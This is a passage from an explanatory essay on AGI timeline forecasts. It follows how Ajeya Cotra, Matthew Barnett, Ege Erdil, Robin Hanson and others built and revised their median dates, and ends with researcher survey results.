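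A common-sense complaint about critics who give no date for AGI is that they can't be shown to be wrong. They can keep a reputation for sobriety for decades, while people who name years are sometimes publicly wrong. Defenders reply that these critics make other forecasts that anyone can check. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Forecasting tournaments can test that directly. Brooks's undated prediction that LLMs would at best find a niche could also be checked, and it has done poorly.

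The reply works only in part, because these smaller forecasts are loosely connected to AGI. They can test how well Narayanan and Kapoor understand the technology, but not whether the two were justified in refusing to date AGI. If AI became much better than people at predicting elections, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about an important limit on AI, but they could still hold that AGI is not a meaningful milestone.

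A fairer test is whether critics are consistent in refusing to name a year. Anyone who says that AGI is too vague to date, and also that it is nowhere near, has given a lower bound. The two claims fit together only if AGI is far off under every reasonable definition. In 2020 a critic could defend that position easily. By 2026 some academics were arguing in *Nature* that machines already had human-level intelligence, while Brooks was still waiting for mouse-level intelligence. The case for refusing to name a single year is stronger now that AGI has already arrived under some definitions and won't arrive until next century under others, but critics can no longer cite that vagueness to reassure people that AGI is a long way off.

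## Why did Ajeya Cotra's median move from 2050 to 2040, and what came next?

Ajeya Cotra put probabilities on particular years, unlike the critics who decline to name one, and published her reasons when she changed those probabilities. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050 in 2020, and she moved it to about 2040 in August 2022. By early 2026 she expected AI to outdo the best human experts at remote work in the early 2030s, though this is a different target from transformative AI.

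### How the 2020 forecast worked

Cotra wrote "Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors" for Open Philanthropy, mostly between May 2019 and July 2020, and posted a draft in September 2020. GPT-3 came out as she was finishing, so she had seen it before she published a median. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described her target in measurable terms, as economic growth becoming ten times faster, so that the economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25.

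Cotra began by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She measured this in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so she looked for comparisons in biology. One estimate, about 10²⁴ FLOP, came from the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. A far larger one came from the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history, and another used the human genome as a guide to the size of the model.

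For other estimates, Cotra imagined an artificial network that did about as much computation per second as a brain, and estimated how much training it would need. That depends on the *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Someone balancing a broom gets feedback in under a second, while someone running a company may wait months. A training example that lasts an hour takes 3,600 times as much computation as one that lasts a second. Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons, and Kokotajlo recalled in *AI Timelines* that she put most of her weight on the medium and long ones.

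She then spread her probability over all these estimates. To allow for the whole approach failing, she gave an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods to a large but not astronomical amount of computation would work.

Finally, she forecast when a developer could afford the training. She assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this would double about every two and a half years. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. The forecast also depended on how much developers would spend. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was the total weight she gave to the estimates of the computation needed that a developer could afford by then.

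A simplified example shows how this produces a median. Suppose the biggest training run of 2020 costs $10 million, which buys 10²⁴ FLOP, and that spending, computation per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms each double every two and a half years. The effective computation available to developers then grows eightfold every two and a half years, or tenfold about every 2.8 years. The weights below are invented, apart from the 20% chance that scaling fails.

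| Computation needed with 2020 methods | Weight | Affordable in | Total probability by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 10% | 2031 | 10% |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 25% | 2039 | 35% |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 25% | 2048 | 60% |
| 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% | 2056 | 80% |
| Scaling 2020 methods fails | 20% | Never | 80% |

The cumulative probability passes 50% in 2048, making that the median. A thousandfold error in the estimate of the computation needed moves the date by only about eight years, because affordable computation grows exponentially. An error in the growth rate matters more because it accumulates every year.

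The model dates the year when someone could afford to train a transformative model, and a developer might take a few more years to build one and put it to use. Cotra later gave her median as about 2050, while Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today*, a summary by her colleague Holden Karnofsky, lists the same forecast as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055, and about 80% by 2100. Her own figure is the right one to compare with her later statements.

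### The 2022 revision

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the whole curve earlier.

| Chance of transformative AI | Year in the 2020 forecast | Year in the 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2032 | About 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | Not given | 2036 |
| 50% | About 2050 | About 2040 |
| 60% | About 2064 | About 2050 |

In two years, Cotra's median went from 30 years away to 18. If she had learned only that transformative AI had not yet arrived, and had thought it equally likely to arrive in any year, her median would have moved to 2052. Her new median was 12 years earlier than that. Her probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 also rose from 15% to 35%. By her own calculation, this meant that what she had learned was about three times as likely in a world where it arrives by then as in one where it doesn't.

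The new numbers were rough, and she expected them to be volatile. Readers noticed that her curve gained only five percentage points between 2026 and 2030, then 20 in the next six years, and that it climbed almost four points a year until 2040 but only one point a year after that. Cotra defended the slowdown after 2040 by arguing that developers were raising their spending quickly from a low base and couldn't keep that up once they were spending tens of billions of dollars on training. Another forecaster agreed but pointed out that she would have to be very sure the slowdown would come in 2040 to draw such a sharp bend there.

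Cotra's first reason for the earlier date, in a list ordered roughly by importance, was that less capable AI might be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research work would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon help build better ones. If researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist and AI made them ten times faster, they would need only one year.

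This change makes her two medians harder to compare. She was still forecasting when AI would transform the economy, but she now assumed that less capable AI could do it. Her argument assumes that a shortage of human labour is what limits AI research. One reader objected that researchers also need computing power for experiments, and that recent progress on benchmarks had come mostly from simple techniques using a lot of it. If that is right, AI could automate most AI research years before it transformed the economy, and some of Cotra's ten-year move would come from forecasting an earlier event.

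Lowering the bar also changed her view of training. In 2020 she thought a transformative model would need to master new skills about as efficiently as a person does. She expected this to require training on very long examples, in which the model learned something hard from scratch, so she raised her estimate of the horizon length to several hours. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that such training took less compute than before. But an AI that wrote code for AI research might not need to learn that way, because there is so much existing code to train on and tests give quick feedback.

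She therefore gave more weight to the possibility that a much larger version of GPT-3 would be enough. Her original short-horizon estimate had assumed training examples averaging about 32 seconds of experience. A language model's examples average about one second, so training one would take about 30 times less computation. She also stopped assuming that progress in hardware and algorithms would follow fixed trends, because companies would invest more in research if AI made money, and AI could do some of that research itself.

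Cotra also moved her median because she corrected her estimate of the price of computing, which had been nearly ten times cheaper in 2020 than she had assumed. In the simplified example, that correction alone would bring every date forward by almost three years.

Only a few items on the list concerned events since 2020. Deep learning had kept improving with scale rather than stalling, which made her modestly more confident in the method. Models had also beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks, though she wasn't sure how much weight to give this.

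Some evidence pointed to a later date. Cotra was surprised that companies had not built more useful products from language models. A 2022 result known as Chinchilla also suggested that a model of a given size needs more training data than she had assumed. She had fixed the size of her model by comparison with the brain, so needing more data made training more expensive and lengthened her forecast. Readers found this odd because Chinchilla had shown how to train models more efficiently.

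Cotra wrote that most of her revision came from "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than from events in the world. The top reasons on her list are all changes in how she pictured the path to transformative AI. ChatGPT can't have contributed, because it came out about four months later.

Cotra also acknowledged that her incentives could bias her forecast. A big change would make people doubt her earlier judgment, which gave her a motive to move too slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and very seldom that they were too early. Most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have told her that her dates were too early.

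### From 2036 to the early 2030s

In November 2023, Cotra gave a median of 2036 for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs, four years earlier than her 2040 median. But the two medians were for different events, so the gap is weak evidence that she had revised her timeline again.

*AI Timelines* gives Cotra's reasons for predicting a later date than Kokotajlo. Language models were still poor at learning new skills as they worked, and they behaved erratically when given strange or hostile inputs. She thought developers could work around both problems but would need more scale and more tinkering than Kokotajlo expected. The products she had pictured for 2021 had not arrived until 2023. She also thought developers would soon buy up the readily available chips, and further growth would then have to wait for the semiconductor industry to expand.

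In the same discussion, she said Kokotajlo was one of a small group of people whose 2020 views had been more correct than hers about how developers would build transformative AI and how fast they would progress. However, she said that in 2020 she had expected more powerful language-model products by 2023 than anyone had built.

Events did prompt Cotra's next revision. Around January 2025, she wrote that her timelines had become "substantially shorter" since that discussion, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. In late 2023 and early 2024, she had funded tests with tasks that take experts 15 minutes to a few hours. She had guessed that agents would get about halfway to the top score by the end of 2024 and reach it in 2026, but they were on course to reach it in early 2025.

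This is better evidence than the reasons in the 2022 post, because she had formed an expectation before the results came in. But consumer assistants developed more slowly than she had expected. She had thought ordinary people would have an assistant that could book flights and restaurants before agents could handle hour-long programming tasks, but none good enough for her to use had appeared. She wrote that if both the assistants and the fast progress on benchmarks had arrived, her timelines would have been as short as Kokotajlo's.

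In 2025, Cotra said her median was one or two years later than that of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, but she didn't give a year. She also said she now deferred heavily to engineers at Redwood and at METR, an evaluation group. A reader added her gap to Greenblatt's figures and got 2031 or 2032. Those dates are for AI that speeds up AI research about as much as ten times the labour would, which is a considerably less demanding target than transformative AI.

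In January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of that year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave a 5% chance that AI would pursue long-term goals in any domain better than the world's leading expert in it, at similar cost. If those chances stayed the same each year, the median would be 2032 for automated research and 2039 for expert-beating AI.

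She evidently expects the second probability to rise. In an 80,000 Hours interview published on February 17, 2026, she said that AI better than any human expert at every task a person can do remotely would come "probably in the early 2030s". The interviewer had asked what she considered most likely, so this is closer to a mode than a median. She also recalled a panel in New York where the moderator asked who thought AI would more likely than not be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands, but she didn't.

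By March, Cotra thought her January forecasts had been too cautious. She had predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of five to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She argued that long projects often consist of shorter tasks, so agents that can work reliably for 80 hours might be able to make continued progress on a project of almost any size.

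She nevertheless kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated in 2026. Other forecasters had told her it seemed high, but she concluded from the new results that it was about right. She thought automation was much more likely within three or five years than in 2026, because AI still seemed worse than people at judging which research was worth doing.

| When | Target | What she said | Implied date |
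|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Transformative AI | Median about 2050 | 2050 |
| August 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar for the AI itself | Median about 2040 | 2040 |
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | Median 13 years away | 2036 |
| Around January 2025 | AI that speeds up AI research like ten times the labour | One or two years after Greenblatt's median | 2031 or 2032, by a reader's sum |
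| January 2026 | Nearly full automation of AI research | 10% by the end of 2026 | No median |
| January 2026 | AI better than the top expert in any domain | 5% by the end of 2026 | No median |
| February 2026 | AI better than any expert at every remote task | Probably the early 2030s | About 2030 to 2034 |
| March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 10% in 2026, much likelier within three or five years | No median |

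Cotra's first two dates are for an effect on the economy, while every target after 2022 is a capability. She expects the economic effect to follow the capability quickly. She thinks AI that outperforms experts might, within a year or two, control enough robots and factories to reproduce itself.

### Was 2050 a foreseeable mistake?

The 2050 median now looks late to many forecasters, including Cotra, and they disagree about whether she could have made a better forecast at the time. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander found most of the model's inputs surprisingly good. Her estimates of how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper were close, so she had in effect predicted the boom in data centres. Even the strange biological comparisons did little to distort the forecast, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Using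 only the comparison with the human brain, with a horizon of hours to days, would have given almost the same date.

Cotra's main error was expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. The later estimate that Alexander uses is 200%, or a tripling. Effective computation, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth the model implied. In the simplified example, tripling algorithmic efficiency every year moves the median from 2048 to 2034 with nothing else changed.

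Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years because researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark but could not yet do so for a transformative model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction. But the evidence available in 2020 would not have moved her forecast near the early 2030s, since using the 16-month figure unchanged would have brought the example's median forward only to 2041.

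Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and other people noticed this weakness. A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist complained about it briefly while making a separate argument about the model's dependence on cheaper chips. A reader of the 2022 post asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, when newer data suggested it doubled every year. She hadn't listed that figure among her corrections, so she moved her median by ten years without fixing the input that turned out to matter most.

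Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks Cotra's whole method was unsound. In his view, the amount of computation AI needs can't be worked out from any biological quantity, and new ideas could make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. He has since said that Cotra would have done better to admit she didn't know, and that if he had to say which way she was wrong, he would say her dates were too late.

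He seems to have been right about the direction. His explanation has held up less well so far, because the forecast was too late mainly because the kind of progress already in the model happened faster than expected. Alexander credits him with reasoning that AI would come early either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and thinks the first has happened.

Cotra's defenders reply that forecasters can also be wrong by being too early, and that she resisted dates such as 2027 when prominent people were promoting them. She has noted that some employees of AI companies predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025. One defender argued that Yudkowsky's public remarks and a bet about 2030 implied a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI that could destroy humanity. The defender saw about an even chance that such AI would arrive after 2037, in which case Cotra's explicit forecast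 would have done better than Yudkowsky's implied one. But a bet is a poor guide to a median, as Marcus's bets show, and Yudkowsky says he has always objected to people trading dates. The defence is stronger for what Cotra said in 2023 than for her 2050 median, since she could have rejected 2027 without choosing a date more than 20 years later.

Some critics suspect that social pressure shaped the result. They point to her own remark that events did not drive the 2022 revision, and ask why further thought moved her in the same direction as the people around her. Alexander was less suspicious after looking into this, because the paper on image classifiers was almost the only measurement available and the other inputs were roughly right. But her revision shows how much room the model left for judgment. She took ten years off the median largely by changing her mind about what kind of AI would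 be enough. She could have made most of those changes in 2020, so 2040 was also a defensible answer then, even assuming good faith.

The 2020 forecast gave about a 10% chance of an early arrival, by 2032. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research argued that this was too low because Cotra had used single growth rates instead of ranges. In the simplified example, the chance by 2034 is 10% if algorithms improve slowly and 60% if they triple in efficiency every year, so a forecaster who thought the two rates equally likely would have said 35%.

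## How did other forecasters with late dates revise them?

Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil each moved a late date about two decades earlier. In 2022, Barnett moved his median from about 2070 to 2047, and between 2023 and 2025 Erdil moved his from about 2063 to about 2045, though they were forecasting different events. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked with both at Epoch AI, puts his date slightly before Erdil's. Robin Hanson extrapolated from past progress and got an estimate of centuries, which language models seem to have changed little.

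### A bet against short timelines

In 2021 Barnett found it hard to see how AI could transform the world within 50 years. He argued that most new technologies take decades to spread, and that governments would slow AI down as they had slowed nuclear power. He also said people had overestimated how general AI was before, when they thought a machine that could play chess would soon do much else.

In April 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against a LessWrong post that had claimed a better than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from being extremely dangerous. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven achievements. They offered an even bet that no more than one would happen before 2026, and the same bet for 2030 if the other side staked three times as much. The list included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, high scores on three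 tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and a $1 billion training run. It also included a robot that could wash dishes and put them away, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake in 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. As with Marcus's bets, readers can't infer a date for AGI from the odds. Barnett also thought AI could do well on benchmarks long before it had much effect on the economy.

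Scores on the mathematics test soon jumped. Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, but brought his median for AGI forward by only a few years. He had finally read the test's problems and found that many were routine. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, so larger models could probably have done much better.

Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett was later shocked at how badly they had chosen nearly every item. For example, the programming test sometimes passed code that was wrong, and spending on training was already growing fast enough to reach $1 billion in time. He still thought they had been right about the dishes. Losing the bet showed that he had misjudged the tests, so his early concession is weaker evidence about AGI than it seems.

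### From 2070 to 2047

In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (December 2022) announced a new median of 2047, with 2035 as the most likely year. He was forecasting the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar importance. According to a comment under the bet, evidently his, his earlier date was about 2070 for AI that would "radically transform the human condition". According to the same comment, his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025.

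The first reason he listed was that he had been wrong about what language models could do. He had expected them to struggle with long chains of reasoning where one mistake could spoil the result. Using ChatGPT persuaded him that this was about as hard for them as summarising a document. It also showed him that he had underestimated GPT-3 because he had never found the right prompts for it. He didn't think ChatGPT itself had major new abilities.

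Barnett had also built a forecasting model that gave a median of 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition. He now took more seriously the possibilities that AI would speed up AI research and that companies would soon spend $10 billion or more on training. Nearly everyone he followed was moving to earlier dates, and he thought this was some evidence for an earlier date, even after allowing for a bandwagon effect.

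His last reason was that he now expected government regulation to delay AI by three to ten years, rather than the 20 he had imagined. If a delay simply adds to the date, this accounts for 10 to 17 of the 23 years by which his median moved. He cited no event for this change, only "reflection", so much of the revision may have had little to do with what models could do.

By March 2025 Barnett sounded more bullish again, but his median date for 30% economic growth had barely moved since ChatGPT. On the podcast *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (Erdil and Barnett, 2025), where the two compared timelines, he gave 10 to 15 years for growth to exceed 5%. For 30% growth, his target in 2022, he gave 20 years or slightly more, which implies 2045 or later.

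Barnett's two figures are consistent. He was 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would produce 30% growth at all. At 75%, the chance of such growth reaches 50% only when the chance that the AI exists reaches 67%. If the median time until the AI arrives is 12.5 years, and it has the same chance of arriving each year, that takes 20 years.

### Why Erdil expected forty years

In the November 2023 discussion by Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, Erdil's median for remote jobs was 40 years, three times as long as Cotra's. He gave a one in three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one in five chance that it would take more than 175. If the chance were the same each year, with the same median, those figures would be 27% and 5%, so he gave unusually high odds to very late dates.

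He reached this estimate by considering two cases. He gave a 50% chance that he would later judge a model by Tom Davidson, which extends Cotra's approach, to have captured all or most of what mattered. If he had been sure of the model, he would have agreed with Cotra. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected it to take about as long as other technologies that nobody has a plan for building.

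A rough calculation shows how much this second possibility contributed. Suppose half of Erdil's probability followed Cotra's 13-year median, with a constant yearly chance. For the whole forecast to have a median of 40 years, the other half would need a median of about 220. (Erdil has said that before he studied AI, he might have guessed 200 years for explosive growth.) A forecast like this is very sensitive to the share that follows Cotra's median. Raising that share from 50% to 58% lowers the overall median to 30 years, and raising it to 74% lowers the median to 20.

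Erdil also distrusted arguments with extraordinary conclusions. His median estimate for when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy was 2177. Kokotajlo thought building models and debating them was a better guide than this kind of distrust.

They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Erdil would multiply the expected wait, while Kokotajlo would add about three years to it. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a plan step by step, but that nobody looks at a steady trend in computer chips and halves its slope to be safe. This is a good argument if the trend measures what you want to predict, but Erdil later argued in an essay that no trend measures how close AI is to doing all remote work.

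Erdil thought an AI laboratory might earn $30 billion a year within ten years, and that AI might win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad within five. He expected AI to be valuable in the way today's technology industry is, but still to lose track of long tasks and be poor at judging which research to pursue. Kokotajlo asked why fixing these faults should take 30 years after 2030 rather than three or 300. Erdil replied that he was giving the betting odds he would accept, based on intuition.

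### The abilities still missing

Patel interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu in April 2025 about Mechanize, their new company for automating work. In the interview, *AGI is still 30 years away*, they explained more concretely why they expected AGI to take so long. They counted the broad abilities AI had gained and noted how much computation had grown with each one.

Since 2012, the computation behind the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and AI had learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason, write code and do mathematics. Besiroglu estimated that AI had gained roughly one big ability every three years, or every three orders of magnitude. He suggested that it might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently, and combine sight, sound and text as people do.

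Besiroglu expected three more abilities to take longer than the nine years implied by a rate of one every three years. He thought developers could increase computation by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power stations and chip factories used up a sizeable share of world output. That increase would be enough for one ability. The other two would need another five or six orders of magnitude, which would take 25 to 30 more years if computation then grew tenfold every five years.

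The argument is weakest in how it counts abilities. If reasoning, coding and mathematics are three abilities instead of one, each gain took about two orders of magnitude more computation, and the remaining wait shrinks by well over a decade. Nobody knows how many abilities are missing, and Patel suggested that there might be none. Turning a language model into a chatbot had taken about 1% more computation, and teaching it to reason had also taken little, so he thought that perhaps teaching it to act independently would take little extra computation too.

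Besiroglu replied that reasoning seemed to require few resources only in hindsight. In 2015, researchers would first have needed tens of thousands of chips and trillions of words of training data. Erdil added that the game-playing program AlphaZero had once looked like a foundation for general intelligence, but researchers who tried to apply it to mathematics had little success.

Erdil's favourite evidence was Claude's attempt to play Pokémon. Claude could tell a player how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, but got stuck there for days when it played the game itself. He connects this with *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that many things that are easy for people are hard for machines. Evolution has had a very long time to refine abilities that everyone shares, such as handling objects or adjusting a plan. It has hardly refined the ability to play chess, which is why people differ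 so much at it. Programs needed about a 100,000-fold improvement in computing and software to get from a club player's level to a world champion's. On this view, a gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence of how soon AI could run an office.

Patel cited METR tests in which the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. By November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models could complete tasks up to 27 hours long. This is evidence against Erdil's March 2025 claim that there was no clear trend in agency to extrapolate, but weaker evidence against his doubts about work in general, because METR's tasks mostly involve software.

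### Revenue, and a second revision

In a March 2025 discussion with Barnett, Erdil said his estimate had fallen from 40 years to "more like 30". The main reason was revenue growth at the leading laboratories, which he had expected to slow as they got bigger. But OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling each year, and he no longer found its forecast of $100 billion by 2029 implausible. AI's progress in mathematics had also surprised him, but he thought it mattered much less because mathematicians account for a tiny part of the economy.

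AI revenue and AI's progress in mathematics had both grown two or three times as fast as Erdil expected, but he shortened his estimate of the time left until AGI by only a quarter. In a later comment under the discussion by Cotra and colleagues, a commenter who is evidently Erdil explained that progress on agency and on staying coherent through long tasks was still roughly on trend. If AI is limited mainly by those abilities, a small revision was reasonable.

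Erdil's forecast shortened by another ten years within a month. In April, he told Patel that AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does by around 2045, 20 years away despite the interview's title. Besiroglu suggested taking five years or 20% off Erdil's figure, which gives 2040 or 2041. On April 26, Erdil (2025) again gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*.

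He does not mention his earlier 30-year estimate in the essay. That estimate, from March, was for AI that *could* do any remote job. Such AI should come no later than full automation, so the change of wording can't explain why the essay's date is earlier. He acknowledged the move from 40 years to 30, but not the later move from 30 to 20, unless he had spoken loosely on the podcast and his view had not shifted.

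In the essay, Erdil estimates that employers worldwide pay about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely, and he treats that as the revenue AI would earn by automating it. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its average rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. If it kept growing by the same dollar amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023, it would take about 250 years. Erdil thinks the answer is somewhere between the two. He points out that internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew a tenth as fast after the dotcom crash.

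In Erdil's middle path, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the target is seven doublings away and the first takes a year, all seven take 26 years. They would take 15 years if growth fell by 20% per doubling, and ten years if it fell by 10%, so Erdil's claim that any slowdown at all would lead to a wait of decades is too strong.

His second argument for 20 years resembles Cotra's comparisons with the brain. He expects AI that does all remote work to need at least as much computation, at first, as the brains of the people it replaces. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, which matches only four million brains on his estimate of 10¹⁵ each. In 20 years, spending of $10 trillion a year might buy 10²⁶, about ten times the total for everyone alive. Since remote workers are a small part of humanity, computation that doubled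 every year would exceed the total for their brains well before 2045.

Erdil doubts that AI could shorten the wait by automating its own research, because he thinks a researcher's job is messier than writing code and experiments need computing power as well as ideas. He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times faster for a few months without much more computing power. He gives full automation of remote work a 30% chance within ten years, which is almost exactly what a constant yearly chance with a 20-year median would imply.

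| Who and when | Target | What he said | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett, before his 2022 update | AI that radically transforms the human condition | About 2070 | 2070 |
| Barnett, December 2022 | World economy growing over 30% a year | Median 2047, mode about 2035 | 2047 |
| Erdil, November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | Median 40 years | 2063 |
| Barnett, March 2025 | Economic growth over 5% a year | 10 to 15 years | 2035 to 2040 |
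| Barnett, March 2025 | Economic growth over 30% a year | 20 years or slightly more | 2045 or later |
| Erdil, March 2025 | Economic growth over 5% a year | About 35 years | 2060 |
| Erdil, March 2025 | AI able to do any remote job | About 30 years | 2055 |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 20 years | 2045 |
| Besiroglu, April 2025 | AI able to do everything a remote worker does | Five years or 20% sooner than Erdil | 2040 or 2041 |

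### Hanson's centuries

Robin Hanson asked experts how far their own subfield of AI had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, then assumed that progress would continue at the same pace. An answer of 10% implies another 180 years, and an answer of 5% implies another 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was centuries away.

The method has the advantage that experts report on progress they have seen in a field they know. But they also have to judge how much progress remains before an endpoint nobody has seen. Kokotajlo considered the method in 2020 and gave it little weight.

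Erdil described to Patel a related argument that he said Hanson likes to make. AI has automated a very small share of the economy, so extending that trend gives a timeline of centuries. Erdil rejects this argument, along with the 250-year estimate that comes from extending Nvidia's revenue in a straight line. The result depends heavily on the assumed growth pattern. If AI automates 1% of work in its first ten years, automating the rest would take another 990 years at a constant rate, but about 13 years if the share doubles every two years.

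In December 2022 Barnett named Hanson as one of the few people who had not moved their dates earlier. In April 2025 Erdil still associated Hanson with "centuries". Both remarks are second-hand, and so weaker evidence than a dated figure from Hanson, but they suggest that GPT-3 and ChatGPT changed his estimate little, if at all.

Hanson's method let him accept that AI had advanced quickly in language and still expect other abilities to take centuries. A language specialist asked in 2023 might have answered 80%, which implies five more years for that subfield. But a specialist in robot hands could still have answered 10%, and a machine can't have all human abilities until the slowest subfield catches up. The share of the economy that AI has automated is even less responsive to advances in language models, because it changes only after businesses start using the models.

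### Which arguments gave way

Barnett's doubt about long chains of reasoning was the easiest to refute, because anyone could test it in ChatGPT. He dropped it within days of ChatGPT's release and rightly changed the date it had helped support. His argument that growth would lag behind AI has lasted much longer. A better chatbot is little evidence of how quickly factories and laws can change, so it was also reasonable for him to barely change his date for 30% growth between 2022 and 2025.

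Erdil's argument from missing abilities is harder to test, since a skeptic can always decide that the latest ability was not important. He guarded against this in 2023 by saying he would move substantially towards Cotra's view if an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at a first-person shooter after an hour's practice. He also estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 in a scenario by Kokotajlo, starting at 6% and rising to 30% at the stage where millions of people treat an AI as a coworker and AI roughly doubles the productivity of researchers at the top laboratories. Cotra gave 75% at that stage. Erdil warned that the stages were too vague for anyone to judge later whether they had happened.

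Kokotajlo described a sharper test in a comment. He wanted AI assistants to replace the engineers who would build and run his machine learning experiments, and thought this would probably happen within four years. He said Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15. The METR results make Kokotajlo's prediction look much stronger. By Erdil's own reasoning, they should also shorten his estimate, because such work needs the independence and coherence he thought AI lacked.

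Surprises affect Hanson's extrapolation the least. This keeps him from overreacting to a good demonstration, but the method would also give almost no warning if progress sped up. He was consistent in keeping it after ChatGPT, though a forecaster who relies on the pace of progress should ask the experts again when that pace appears to change.

On the podcast, Barnett asked Erdil why, if every revision makes the date earlier, he doesn't make the whole change at once. The same challenge applies to Barnett. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised often enough to show a bias. His 2023 forecast suggests a better answer. Someone who gives even odds that scaling will work should expect to move the date earlier several times if it does. Making the whole change at once would mean treating scaling's success as certain.

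## Did the skeptics move more than the rest of the field?

The skeptics who published numbers shortened their forecasts about as much as AI researchers and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions). One of them, Ege Erdil, now gives an earlier date than the median expert on a large forecasting panel. Critics like Marcus and Brooks can't be compared this way because they mostly gave bounds on the date rather than estimates of it.

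### Eighteen guesses in 2018

In 2018, Martin Ford asked 23 experts for the year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely, and 18 gave one. According to Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI*, the average was 2099. The guesses ranged from Kurzweil's 2029 to Brooks's 2200, with a median of 2093, and four were 2040 or earlier. Brooks's guess alone raised the average by about six years.

Dates around the end of the century were therefore ordinary among famous researchers at the time. Booch's "few generations" and a guess of 2100 from Marcus would both have been near the middle of Ford's list. But the average comes from only 18 widely scattered guesses, and a different 18 people could easily have given an average ten years earlier or later.

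### Surveys of AI researchers

Larger surveys of less famous researchers gave much earlier dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, of whom 352 replied. The average of their probability curves gave a 50% chance that within 45 years, or by 2061, machines would be able to do every task.

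AI Impacts, a research group that runs many of these surveys, keeps a table of later results. The 2022 and 2023 surveys repeated the 2016 wording, but the 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked about "every or almost every task" that people can do now.

| Survey | People who answered | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Up to 352 | 2061 |
| 2018 | 164 | 2074 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2059 |
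| 2022 | 461 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 |

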